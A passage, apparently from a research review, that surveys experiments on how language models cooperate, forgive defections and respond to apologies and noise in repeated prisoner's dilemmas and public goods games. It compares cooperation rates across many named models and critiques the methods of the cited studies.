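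Llama's forgiveness was especially sensitive to the prompt. It disappeared when the prompt also said that each round had a 1% chance of being the last, which should barely matter to a player who expects "several rounds". Affonso registered tests with other cover stories, goals and personalities but did not run them at scale, so the p and q of the 25 models come from one style of prompt.

### Newer models and a chance to make amends

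*From Apology to Action* (2026) tests newer models in a game where agents could apologise and pay compensation before they played again. After being exploited, agents running on a Mistral model defected in 59 of 60 trials, Gemini agents in 39, Claude agents in 28 and GPT-5.5 agents in 2. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated with the offender in 97% of trials, whereas none of the OpenAI models in Affonso's study forgave more than 18% of defections.

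The two figures measure different things. An offender who apologises or pays gives the victim a reason to expect better behaviour, which a bare record of moves does not. GPT-5.5 may still answer an unexplained defection harshly. Neither Affonso nor Pal and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 or later flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4, so their rates should not be applied to these models.

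### Play against many known strategies

Scripted opponents that defect once, always or at random represent only a few of the partners a model might meet. Singh and colleagues tested language models against 240 strategies from the tournament literature and report that the models did at least as well as tit-for-tat and the other leading strategies. The models rarely defected first, retaliated when provoked and forgave some defections. They often settled into mutual cooperation with mostly cooperative strategies and shifted towards defection against frequent defectors. Affonso found similar conditional behaviour in most models.

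Singh and colleagues also changed the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game and measured how many rounds players took to adapt. In their table, the best model took 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4, though only ten people took part. But in the introduction, the models are said to have adapted 24.5 rounds more slowly than people, and in the list of contributions they are described as worse at adapting.

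Some of the payoffs look impossible, too. A player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds earns at most 3 points in each of those rounds and 5 in each of the others, so its average can't exceed 3.37. The table lists 4.25 points for the model with this cooperation rate, which could only be right if the two figures cover different rounds. The main text does not name the models or give their forgiveness rates. The experiment supports the general picture of conditional play, but it doesn't show how forgiving any particular model is.

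### Cooperation that ignores the partners

A model that cooperates with copies of itself may be reciprocating, or it may be following a habit that happens to suit its partners. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two using a ten-round game for six players. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool every round. The players keep what they have left if the pool reaches 120 units. Otherwise, they lose everything with a known probability, called the risk.

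An equal split requires 20 units from each player, or 2 per round. Each player keeps 20 if the group meets the target this way, or 40 if nobody pays and the disaster does not strike. At a risk of 50%, both plans leave each player with 20 on average, so paying is better for the group only when the risk is above 50%.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. Playing with copies of themselves, four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and the money was wasted. When asked separately, several models correctly identified the more profitable plan at each risk, but they kept paying about the same amount. Removing moral language from the prompt made no difference. When the prompt added that only their own final payoff mattered, most models paid less at zero risk, but only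 GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

To test how the models treated defectors, Huynh and colleagues grouped each one with five scripted partners who never paid. One player can't raise 120 units alone, so the best response is to pay nothing from the start, but no model did so. This alone doesn't prove that the models ignored their partners, because a tit-for-tat player would also pay in the first round, before it had seen anyone defect.

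Later payments are stronger evidence. If only the model pays, at 2 units per round, the pool holds 12 after six rounds. All six players paying the maximum from then on could add only 96 more, which would not reach the target. Two of the models kept paying after the outcome was settled, either because the target had become impossible or because partners who always paid the maximum had already met it. Neither kindness to the group nor hope of a better result can justify such payments.

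In the mixed groups, a fixed habit could make the group miss its target. This often happened when five players paid exactly their share and one stopped paying in the last round. A group that had paid more than necessary could still reach the target despite the missing payment.

These results are compatible with the low forgiveness rates in two-player games. A player who stops contributing to a common pool harms the partners who contributed as well as the defector, while retaliation in a two-player prisoner's dilemma harms only the defector. The prompt also mentioned the target and the number of rounds, which makes 2 units per round an obvious answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a strict reciprocator in Affonso's games, was among the models that failed to find the best response here, so its behaviour towards one defector poorly predicts how it will treat several partners at once.

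## Do models cooperate because they expect further rounds?

A model may cooperate in a repeated game because it expects later rounds in which its partner can repay cooperation or punish defection, so that cooperating now earns more points overall. Or it may have a general preference for cooperation, perhaps acquired in training, and would cooperate even if no rounds followed. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons from a cooperation rate alone, but the two kinds of model should behave differently when the number of rounds changes.

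Suppose a player values each of its own cooperative moves at w extra points. In a single round with a cooperating partner and the usual payoffs, it gets 3 + w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates only if w is at least 2. If another round follows with probability δ and the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

(R + w)/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which gives δ ≥ (T − R − w)/(T − P).

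The threshold is 0.5 when w = 0 and 0.25 when w = 1. When w = 2, the player needs no further rounds to cooperate. A mild preference lowers the threshold, so the two reasons can work together. The table shows the two extreme cases, each with a partner that cooperates as long as the player does.

| Situation | Only future points matter (w = 0) | Strong standing preference (w above 2) |
|---|---|---|
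| Single round | Defects | Cooperates |
| δ rises from 0.25 to 0.75 | Can switch from defection to cooperation | Cooperates at both values |
| Announced last round | Defects | Cooperates |
| All payoffs grow by the same factor | No change | Defects once the stakes are large enough |

A player's preference for cooperating can also depend on whether its partner has cooperated. Such a player would still cooperate with a cooperative partner in the last round, but would defect against one that had defected.

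### The same games played once and repeatedly

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single and repeated play in four games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The second is a three-player public goods game in which the players share 1.5 times whatever they contribute. The third is a version of the trust game in which both players choose at the same time. The fourth is the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5 and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. When any of these games is played only once, players who care only about their own points end up defecting.

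The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own total points, and labelled the moves neutrally. In the repeated games, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round and listed the previous three rounds. The researchers ran 15 rounds instead of ending games at random, and weighted each round by the chance that a randomly ended game would have reached it. The first three rounds carry about half of the weight.

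To combine games with different payoffs, they rescaled the average payoff so that it is 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, players average 1 point if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates, so an average of 1.77 becomes 0.77. All payoffs in the table are rescaled this way.

| Game | Played once | Repeated | Repeated, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
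| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.99 |

When they played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, and it contributed in only about 20% of public goods games. Repeating the game recovered 59% of the possible gain from cooperation. A strong general preference for cooperating can't explain the difference between single and repeated games, because models with that preference would have cooperated in the single round too.

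The instructions limit this conclusion, because telling a model to maximise its own points asks it to set aside any preference for cooperation. The prompt for the repeated games also included the strategic argument for cooperating, which is that the partner would see the model's moves in future rounds and that this might influence the partner's decisions. The experiment shows that these models can act on the value of future rounds, but it doesn't establish why they cooperate when nobody gives them this goal. GPT-4 cooperated first in 88% of Bauer and colleagues' single-round games, where future rounds could not have been the reason. A selfish goal can also nearly eliminate cooperation in repeated games, as it did for three of the five models in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

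Scores also differ widely between games, which the average doesn't show. The trust game has the highest score, 0.89, which means that senders invested about 89% of the time. The score doesn't measure how often receivers repaid them, because the two players earn 20 points between them if the sender invests and 8 if it doesn't, and repayment only divides that total. In the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round even when the game was repeated. This lowers the score considerably because early rounds carry so much weight.

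Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasons. Arguments about influencing or trusting the partner were frequent in repeated games, while arguments about the common good were almost absent from single-round games. This fits the view that the models cooperated because they expected further rounds, though their written reasons may not reflect what produced their decisions.

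### What the selection test adds

The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users move to better-performing models. The six models start with equal shares of the population. In each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more against the current population gain share from those that earn less. The models themselves do not learn.

In single-round games, this selection lowers the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because models that always defect replace those that sometimes cooperate, such as GPT-4o. In repeated games, it raises the average score from 0.59 to 0.99. Models that cooperate with one another do best in these games, and as they spread, they meet uncooperative partners less often. In the repeated public goods game, for example, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and GPT-5.2 earn similar amounts in the original mix (1.20 and 1.16), but against the final population Gemini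 earns 1.50 and GPT-5.2 earns 1.29.

The 0.99 figure thus describes the models that survive, while 0.59 is the better guide to what happens when these six models meet at random. The simulation also relies on little data, because each combination of models played only three times. The researchers also tested other ways of supporting cooperation. Players averaged 0.70 when they could let a mediator choose for them and 0.80 when they could agree on binding payments. Players did much worse than in ordinary repetition when their partners changed every round and they had only a record of past behaviour to go on.

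### Changing the chance of another round

Switching from a one-round game to a repeated game changes much of the prompt, including the history and the explanation of the rules. Changing only δ is a cleaner test if the values tested lie on both sides of the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Three experiments differ in this respect.

| | Values of δ | Grim-trigger threshold | Result |
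|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 0.25, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.5 | Gemini defected at 0.25, OpenAI's model kept cooperating |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.54 | More cooperation when further rounds were possible |
| Tewolde and colleagues | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5 | No clear change |

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Gemini model. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies with high average scores then gained copies at the expense of the rest. The prompt gave the chance that the game would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75% depending on the tournament. Matches averaged about ten, four or 1.3 rounds respectively.

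When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, δ is only 0.25. Cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is then worth 4 points and defecting 5.33. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to defecting in this tournament, as a player interested only in future points should, while GPT-4o mini went on cooperating. By the formula above, GPT-4o mini would have to value each cooperative move at 1 point or more for cooperation to make sense against a grim-trigger partner. It may also have given little weight to the stated probability. In one of the seven tournaments, Gemini's copies displaced all but one of the competing strategies, including OpenAI's model.

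The models had to explain each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue from nearly 32,000 explanations that the models take the length of the game into account. But a model can mention the game's length and still misjudge how it should affect play. In one match with a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini defected against generous tit-for-tat and wrote that it should favour short-term points because the game might stop. That version of the strategy forgives 10% of defections. From any round in which it cooperates, steady cooperation against it earns an expected 12 points, and steady defection only 9.2.

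The tournaments can't fully separate the effect of δ from the effect of the partners' behavior. As defecting strategies spread, a model meets more defection and may retaliate more, even if it ignores the chance of another round. First moves would be more informative, since the partner hasn't done anything yet. The researchers also ran each tournament only once, so some of the differences may be random.

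Zheng and colleagues followed an experiment with people more closely, copying Dal Bó's comparison of random and known endings. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each player earned 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator 10. The threshold for sustaining cooperation is therefore δ = (100−65)/(100−35) = 0.54, just above the middle value of δ they used. A player who cooperates only to earn more points later could do so at δ = 0.75, but should defect in every round of the matching game, where players knew there would be four rounds.

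The models, like people, cooperated more when future interaction was possible. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models follow such rules more rigidly than people and adjust less to changes in the game. The result supports the idea that models cooperate because they expect further rounds. But when δ, the probability of another round, is 0, the game is played only once, so the models could be distinguishing single from repeated games without weighing how likely another round is. Comparing cooperation at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, which lie on either side of the threshold, tests more directly whether they weigh that probability.

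Tewolde and colleagues varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma and found scores of 0.86 at δ = 0.7, 0.77 at 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.9. They describe repetition as insensitive to δ and note that Pal and colleagues found the same. This is weak evidence that the models ignore the future, because cooperation is an equilibrium, and even risk dominant, at all three values. With these payoffs, risk dominance requires a δ of at least 2/3. A player who calculated perfectly and cared only about points could therefore cooperate equally often at all three values. A test at δ = 0.3 would have distinguished that player from one with a standing preference for cooperation.

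In their literature review, Anwar and Georgalos describe models that cooperated at high rates, mostly as unconditional cooperators or tit-for-tat players, and hardly reacted to δ (the chance of another round) or to the reward for mutual cooperation. Experienced people react strongly to both. Together, the experiments suggest that many models recognise a repeated game and cooperate more in it. There is little evidence that they adjust smoothly to changes in δ, though Gemini 2.5 Flash may be an exception.

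### The announced last round

A player who cooperates only for the sake of later rounds should stop cooperating in an announced last round. In Affonso's cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time up to round 9, but never in round 10, the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 began at nearly 100% and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were similar, at 56.3% and 58.9%. All three Claude models cooperated far more than people, who usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

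Strict backward induction would have led Gemini to defect from round 1, but it doesn't apply to the many scripted opponents that simply responded to earlier moves. The possible totals against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game with the usual payoffs are as follows.

| Plan against tit-for-tat | Points |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in all ten rounds | 30 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 |
| Cooperate for eight rounds, then defect twice | 30 |
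| Always defect | 14 |

Gemini 3 Pro tended to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, the strategy that earns the most. Affonso compares this with a well-known model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. Gemini's explanations used words like "trust" and "reputation" in earlier rounds, and "strategic" and "defect" in the last. Its cooperation fell to zero in round 10, which is strong evidence that the number of remaining rounds affected whether it cooperated. The choice of opponents can't explain the drop, because Gemini defected in that round even against partners that had always cooperated.

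The figure for Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. Under the usual payoffs, a model that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner gives up only 2 of a possible 32 points, so even a modest preference for cooperation could explain the figure.

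Affonso acknowledges another possibility, that these models are not inclined to reason backwards when they decide whether to cooperate. A model might continue a pattern of nine cooperative rounds without considering that the tenth is different. We can't distinguish this from a deliberate sacrifice by looking only at the model's move, but asking it separately which move would earn more in round 10 would help. Huynh and colleagues did something similar in their public-goods experiment, where several models identified the more profitable plan but did not follow it. Models therefore don't always cooperate because they fail to recognize the best move, though Huynh and colleagues did not test Opus.

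The results for single-round games are also evidence against models valuing cooperation for its own sake in every situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69% of the time in Affonso's repeated games, but it nearly always defected when Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points in a single-round game. If it does prefer to cooperate, an ordinary instruction can override that preference, or the preference may apply only to partners who have already cooperated, which no partner has had a chance to do in a single-round game.

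The 57% also depends on the scripted opponents. Some of them always defected or chose at random, and a reciprocator would retaliate against these in round 10 as in any other round. Suppose Opus 4.6 kept its overall rates (p = 92.8%, q = 4.5%) in round 10 and 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9. It would then cooperate in

0.59 × 92.8% + 0.41 × 4.5% ≈ 57%

of last rounds, with no end effect at all. Partners cooperated in about 72% of the rounds Opus responded to over the whole game. If that was also true of round 9, the same rates would give 68%, and the shortfall would suggest that Opus defected somewhat more at the end.

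The number could therefore mean that Opus almost always cooperated with cooperative partners and retaliated against the others. A different selection of scripts would have produced a different percentage from the same model. Opus's rate of cooperation in round 10 with partners that had cooperated in round 9 would be more informative. The sample is also small. Opus cooperated in 41 of 72 cooperation games, or 56.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 68%. Even the lower end is far from Gemini's zero, so the difference between the two models is real, whatever its cause.

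### When the players do not know which round is last

A final-round test works only if the players know that the round is final. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier paper on this point in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had seven models play 400 prisoner's dilemmas of 15 rounds each, with the usual payoffs and the option to exchange messages and make promises. The first version of the paper described the games as having a random length with a known upper limit, and treated cooperation as a departure from backward induction. But the prompt showed the current round number and contained nothing about when the game would end.

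The models cooperated in about 95% of valid replies in rounds 1 and 2 and in about 90% in rounds 11 to 15. If they had known that round 15 was the last, such steady cooperation would suggest a standing preference for cooperating or a failure to reason backwards from the final round. But they did not know, so they might also have cooperated to the end only to earn points in future rounds.

A recording error had also produced a false decline in cooperation. The researchers limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2, a reasoning model, often reached the limit before answering. The program recorded its empty replies as defections, which affected 1,498 of its 1,920 moves and made cooperation appear to fall to 76%. A reader who believed the players knew the length of the game could easily have mistaken this drop for defection near the end.

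GPT-5 Mini cooperated only 6% of the time in Affonso's games, where the last round was announced. In the corrected data for the 15-round games, where the ending was hidden, it made about 18% of the valid moves. Average cooperation in those games stayed near 90%, so GPT-5 Mini must have cooperated in at least 40% of its moves. The hidden ending may have contributed to this difference, but so may the promises and the more cooperative partners. An experiment that changed only whether the last round was announced would show how much cooperation depends on the announcement.

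### Multiplying the stakes

If models weigh present gains against future ones, multiplying every payoff by 10 should not change their choices. It multiplies both the gain from defecting and the later loss by 10, so the factor cancels in the threshold (T − R)/(T − P). In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this prediction to test five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20.

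Each model played ten-round games against copies of itself, and the players were told in advance when the games would end. The prompt described two suspects under interrogation who try to keep their penalties low. Both receive a penalty of 2 if they cooperate with each other and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the cooperator receives 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and played 10,000 games in five languages. They also told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

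Cooperation changed substantially with the scale of the penalties, and the models often moved in opposite directions. Neither of the two reasons for cooperating would produce this pattern on its own. A player who cares only about penalties should not react to the scale. One with a fixed preference for cooperating should cooperate less as the penalties grow, because the same preference has to outweigh a larger gain from defecting. That could explain a model whose cooperation falls as the scale rises, but not one whose cooperation increases.

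At the smallest stakes, where no penalty in the prompt was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern at larger scales. The Chinese and Arabic prompts may have confused the models, because they listed penalties but asked the players to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five languages as five different prompts, not as translations of the same one.

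They also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. Part of what looks like a preference for cooperation may therefore be a tendency to repeat earlier choices, which would also lead a model that had been cooperating to cooperate in the last round.

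## What stops cooperation from resuming after a defection, and what restores it?

When both players are defecting, cooperation can return only if one of them cooperates first and accepts the lowest payoff for that round. This makes sense if the partner is likely to cooperate in return, but it gains nothing against a partner that always defects. A model that mistakes the first kind of partner for the second may keep defecting when one cooperative move could have restored mutual cooperation.

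### A tit-for-tat partner mistaken for a permanent defector

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tracked what a model believed about its partner as it chose each move. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering, played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted opponents: an unconditional cooperator, a permanent defector, a random player, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt gave the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 70% chance that each round would be followed by another. It listed only the last ten rounds and did not name the opponent's strategy.

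The researchers split the model's reasoning in each round into sentences. After each sentence, they cut off the text and added a multiple-choice question about which of the five strategies the opponent was using. They read the probability the model assigned to each answer letter instead of letting it write an answer. They did the same with a second question about the next move.

The table compares readings taken from the prompt alone with readings taken after the full reasoning. It leaves out grim trigger because the best move against it depends on whether the model has already defected.

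| Opponent | Right strategy identified, prompt alone | After reasoning | Probability of defecting, prompt alone | After reasoning | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% | Defect |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% | Defect |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 29% | 65% | Cooperate |

Reasoning improved the model's play against the first three opponents and harmed it against tit-for-tat. It also at least doubled the probability of defecting against each of the four, so some of the harm may come from a general shift towards defection, which is the right choice against the other three. The model's beliefs about its opponent seem to matter too, since the shift was smallest against tit-for-tat and the model tended to cooperate in the rounds where it recognised that strategy.

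The partner in these games played tit-for-tat, which never defects first, so whenever cooperation broke down, the model had defected first. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten, while the average probability it assigned to the partner's actual strategy fell from 56% to 43%. As the partner copied its defections, the model increasingly mistook it for a permanent defector. In round 17 of one game, the model briefly considered that the partner might be playing tit-for-tat, but then shifted to the idea that the partner was trying to punish or exploit it, and defected.

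Almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat ended with a wrong belief. In 94.6% of those, the model had given the right answer earlier in the same reasoning. In round 10 of one game, for example, the probability of tit-for-tat was close to 100% from about the 50th sentence to the 67th. The model then reread one of its own earlier defections in the record, and by the 75th sentence the probability was near zero.

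The 94.6% figure is less striking than it sounds because the model picked tit-for-tat about half the time before any reasoning, and a reading that swings back and forth over dozens of sentences will often pass through the right answer. Still, it shows that the model had considered the correct explanation and dropped it. The researchers call this premature commitment, but within a round the belief settled late, typically after 88% of the reasoning, compared with 29% against a permanent defector. The commitment is easier to see across rounds, as the model expressed less and less confusion whether its belief was right or wrong.

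### Why the mistake is hard to correct

After ten straight rounds of mutual defection, the model's partner could be a permanent defector, a tit-for-tat player or a grim-trigger player. All three would answer another defection with defection, so defecting again confirms the model's prediction that the partner will defect but doesn't reveal which strategy the partner is using. Only a cooperative move can reveal a tit-for-tat partner, because the other two would keep defecting.

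The model risks few points in this test, in which it cooperates once and then defects while it waits for the partner's response. If it always defects instead, it earns 1 point a round, for an expected total of 1/(1−0.7) = 3.33 points when the chance of another round is 70%. The test gives the following totals.

Against a permanent defector or grim trigger: 0 + 0.7 × 3.33 = 2.33

Against tit-for-tat: 0 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.7² × 7 = 6.93

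The 7 in the second line is the value of restoring steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, which brings nothing in the first round and 3 points in each later one. If b is the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, the test is worthwhile when

6.93b + 2.33(1−b) ≥ 3.33, which gives b ≥ 0.22.

A player that thinks the three strategies are equally likely would set b at one third and should try cooperating. If it were nearly certain that its opponent was a permanent defector, it should not try, so it would never find out if it was wrong.

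The ten-round limit on the record makes the mistake more likely, because the prompt soon drops the early rounds, in which the partner cooperated until the model defected. The researchers acknowledge that several opponents can then look the same, so a wrong belief is not always a failure of reasoning. A longer record would preserve the evidence, but *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer recall erodes cooperation. In that paper's prisoner's dilemma, however, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered without written reasoning, whether the record covered no rounds or 80.

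Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube also looked for ideas that the model did not write down, using a method that estimates which words its internal state makes more likely. In the round 17 described above, "exploit" and related words appeared in these readings 605 tokens before the model wrote any of them. Such words may often refer to the model's own opportunities to exploit its partner rather than to an unstated fear of being exploited, because across all games they were most common against the random player and the unconditional cooperator, the easiest partners to exploit.

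The diagnosis is based on only one model with 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the flagship models of 2026, and on partners that never changed their strategy. The researchers did not test whether correcting the model's belief would make it cooperate. The closest test is Akata and colleagues' experiment, in which a warning about mistakes led GPT-4 to resume cooperation.

### Accidents between written strategies

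Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied real accidents by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies in advance. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompts. The first prompt described the game in game-theory terms, the second had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation. GPT-4o translated all the strategies into Python programs, which played one another for 1,000 rounds at the usual payoffs. In the noisy games, each player's intended move had a 10% chance of switching to the opposite move.

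Most cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated first and then roughly followed tit-for-tat. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies tried cooperating after several consecutive rounds of mutual defection, which the DeepSeek model seldom did. Willis and colleagues report no forgiveness rates, but the points that cooperative strategies earned against one another can be compared with those of familiar strategies.

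With 10% noise, an unconditional cooperator cooperates in 90% of rounds. Two players using generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3 cooperate in about 79%, two tit-for-tat players in 50%, and two grim-trigger players eventually in only 10%, all by accident. If each player cooperates in a share x of rounds, independently of the other, both average 3x² + 5x(1−x) + (1−x)² points per round. The last four rows of the table give the resulting long-run averages.

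| Points per round when two such strategies meet | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, game-theory prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, disguised | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, game-theory prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewritten | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, disguised | 2.64 | 2.51 |
| *Always cooperate* | 3 | 2.89 |
| *Generous tit-for-tat* | 3 | 2.74 |
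| *Tit-for-tat* | 3 | 2.25 |
| *Grim trigger* | 3 | 1.29 |

GPT-4o's cooperative strategies coped with accidents nearly as well as generous tit-for-tat, and equally well under the disguised prompt. Claude's, though also meant to be cooperative, did worse than plain tit-for-tat under the first two prompts. Willis and colleagues infer that about half of these rounds ended in mutual defection, but an average of 2.07 points is compatible with anything from 29% to 47%, depending on how many rounds had only one defector.

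The disguised prompt made a large difference to Claude. Willis and colleagues suggest that a real-world setting helped it understand that a hostile move might be an accident. That explanation would fit GPT-4's response to the warning about mistakes. People in Fudenberg and colleagues' games also let more first defections go unpunished when they knew accidents could happen.

### Who benefits from noise?

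Willis and colleagues also simulated what happens when successful strategies spread. They started with four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral players. Each player drew a new strategy of its type for every match. After each round of matches, the simulation copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its points, and removed another at random. It stopped when only one type remained. If the types did equally well, each would take over in a third of the simulations.

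Noise made aggressive takeovers more common, with the rate rising from 4% to 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the game-theory prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask deliberate aggression, because the victim can't be sure a defection was intended. The payoffs support this for the disguised prompt, where noise raised the aggressive strategies' average score against cooperative ones from 2.29 to 2.53 points for GPT-4o and from 2.24 to 2.42 for Claude.

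With the game-theory prompt, however, noise raised the score of Claude's aggressive strategies against cooperative ones only from 1.42 to 1.45 points. The aggressive strategies spread more easily with noise mainly because the cooperative strategies failed to recover from accidents and lost almost a full point a round when they played one another.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* repeats the experiment with four newer models. Noise increased aggressive takeovers in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. The next table covers the game-theory prompt. Its first two columns show how often aggressive and cooperative strategies cooperated when they met each other in games without noise.

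| Model | Aggressive strategies cooperate | Cooperative strategies cooperate | Aggressive takeovers, no noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 37% | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 29.8% | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 8.8% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 63.0% | 14% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2% | 14% |

The newer models' cooperative strategies cooperated almost exactly as often as their partners did. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, or one round in 1,000, as expected from a player that opens with cooperation and then copies its partner. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated considerably more often than their partners. This lowers their payoff against an aggressive partner but helps a pair recover from accidental defections, which may be why noise increased aggressive takeovers by only 2 points for GPT-4o.

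Five models are too few to establish this, and GPT-4o's takeover rates each come from 100 simulations, compared with 500 for the newer models. GPT-4o's takeover rate rose by 9 and 10 points with the other two prompts. The models may also write more forgiving strategies when they know about the noise. In most of the newer models' noisy simulations, aggressive strategies still took over no more than a third of the time, so noise mostly removed a disadvantage rather than giving them an advantage.

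The paper also tentatively suggests that Claude has become more robust to noise. Across the three prompts, noise reduced takeovers by cooperative strategies by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a switch between cooperative and neutral strategies matters little, because the two behave almost alike. Noise also increased takeovers by aggressive strategies by an average of 17 points for the newer model and 12 for the older one, which is evidence against greater robustness. Neither difference between the models is large enough to rule out chance.

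Some of the results may also depend on the translation into Python, since each developer's own model translated its strategies in the newer experiment. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, had GPT-5.4 Mini translate all the strategies written by four Chinese models. With this translator and no noise, cooperative strategies were the most frequent winners in 6 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. A check with a different translator raised the number to 9. (The paper attributes the same weakness to the original experiment, but Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate both models' strategies.)

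Takeover rates are also an indirect measure of forgiveness, since they don't reveal how many rounds a pair needs to recover from an accident.

### Who apologises, and who cooperates afterwards

Players in these noisy games can't explain an accident or make up for it. *From Apology to Action* tests whether agents cooperate again when they can do these things. The researchers ran 8,640 trials with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. In each trial, they told two copies of the same model how the last round had supposedly ended. Each copy could then apologise in up to 30 words. After seeing the other's message, each copy chose one final move.

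The standard version used the same penalties as Han and colleagues' interrogation game, in which a player who defects alone receives no penalty and its partner receives 10. The lone defector can be called the offender and its partner the victim.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, whether or not their partner also defected, and rarely apologised otherwise. When the prompt described only the last round, Claude apologised in 17 of 30 trials as the offender and in 6 of 30 as the victim. Mistral apologised in all 30 trials in each role, so its apologies didn't show who was at fault.

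Most trials also described the previous round, including who had apologised. Those earlier apologies strongly affected Claude. As the offender, it apologised in about 70% of trials if both players had apologised in the previous round, but in only 23% if it alone had. Mistral now apologised slightly more often as the victim than as the offender.

An apology can fail because the offender defects again or because the victim retaliates. An overall cooperation rate does not distinguish the two, so the table shows them separately for trials in which the offender apologised. The first pair of columns covers trials in which the offender could not pay compensation, and the second covers trials in which it did.

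| Model | Free apology: offender cooperates | Free apology: victim cooperates | Paid apology: offender cooperates | Paid apology: victim cooperates | Trials with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% | 29 of 30 |
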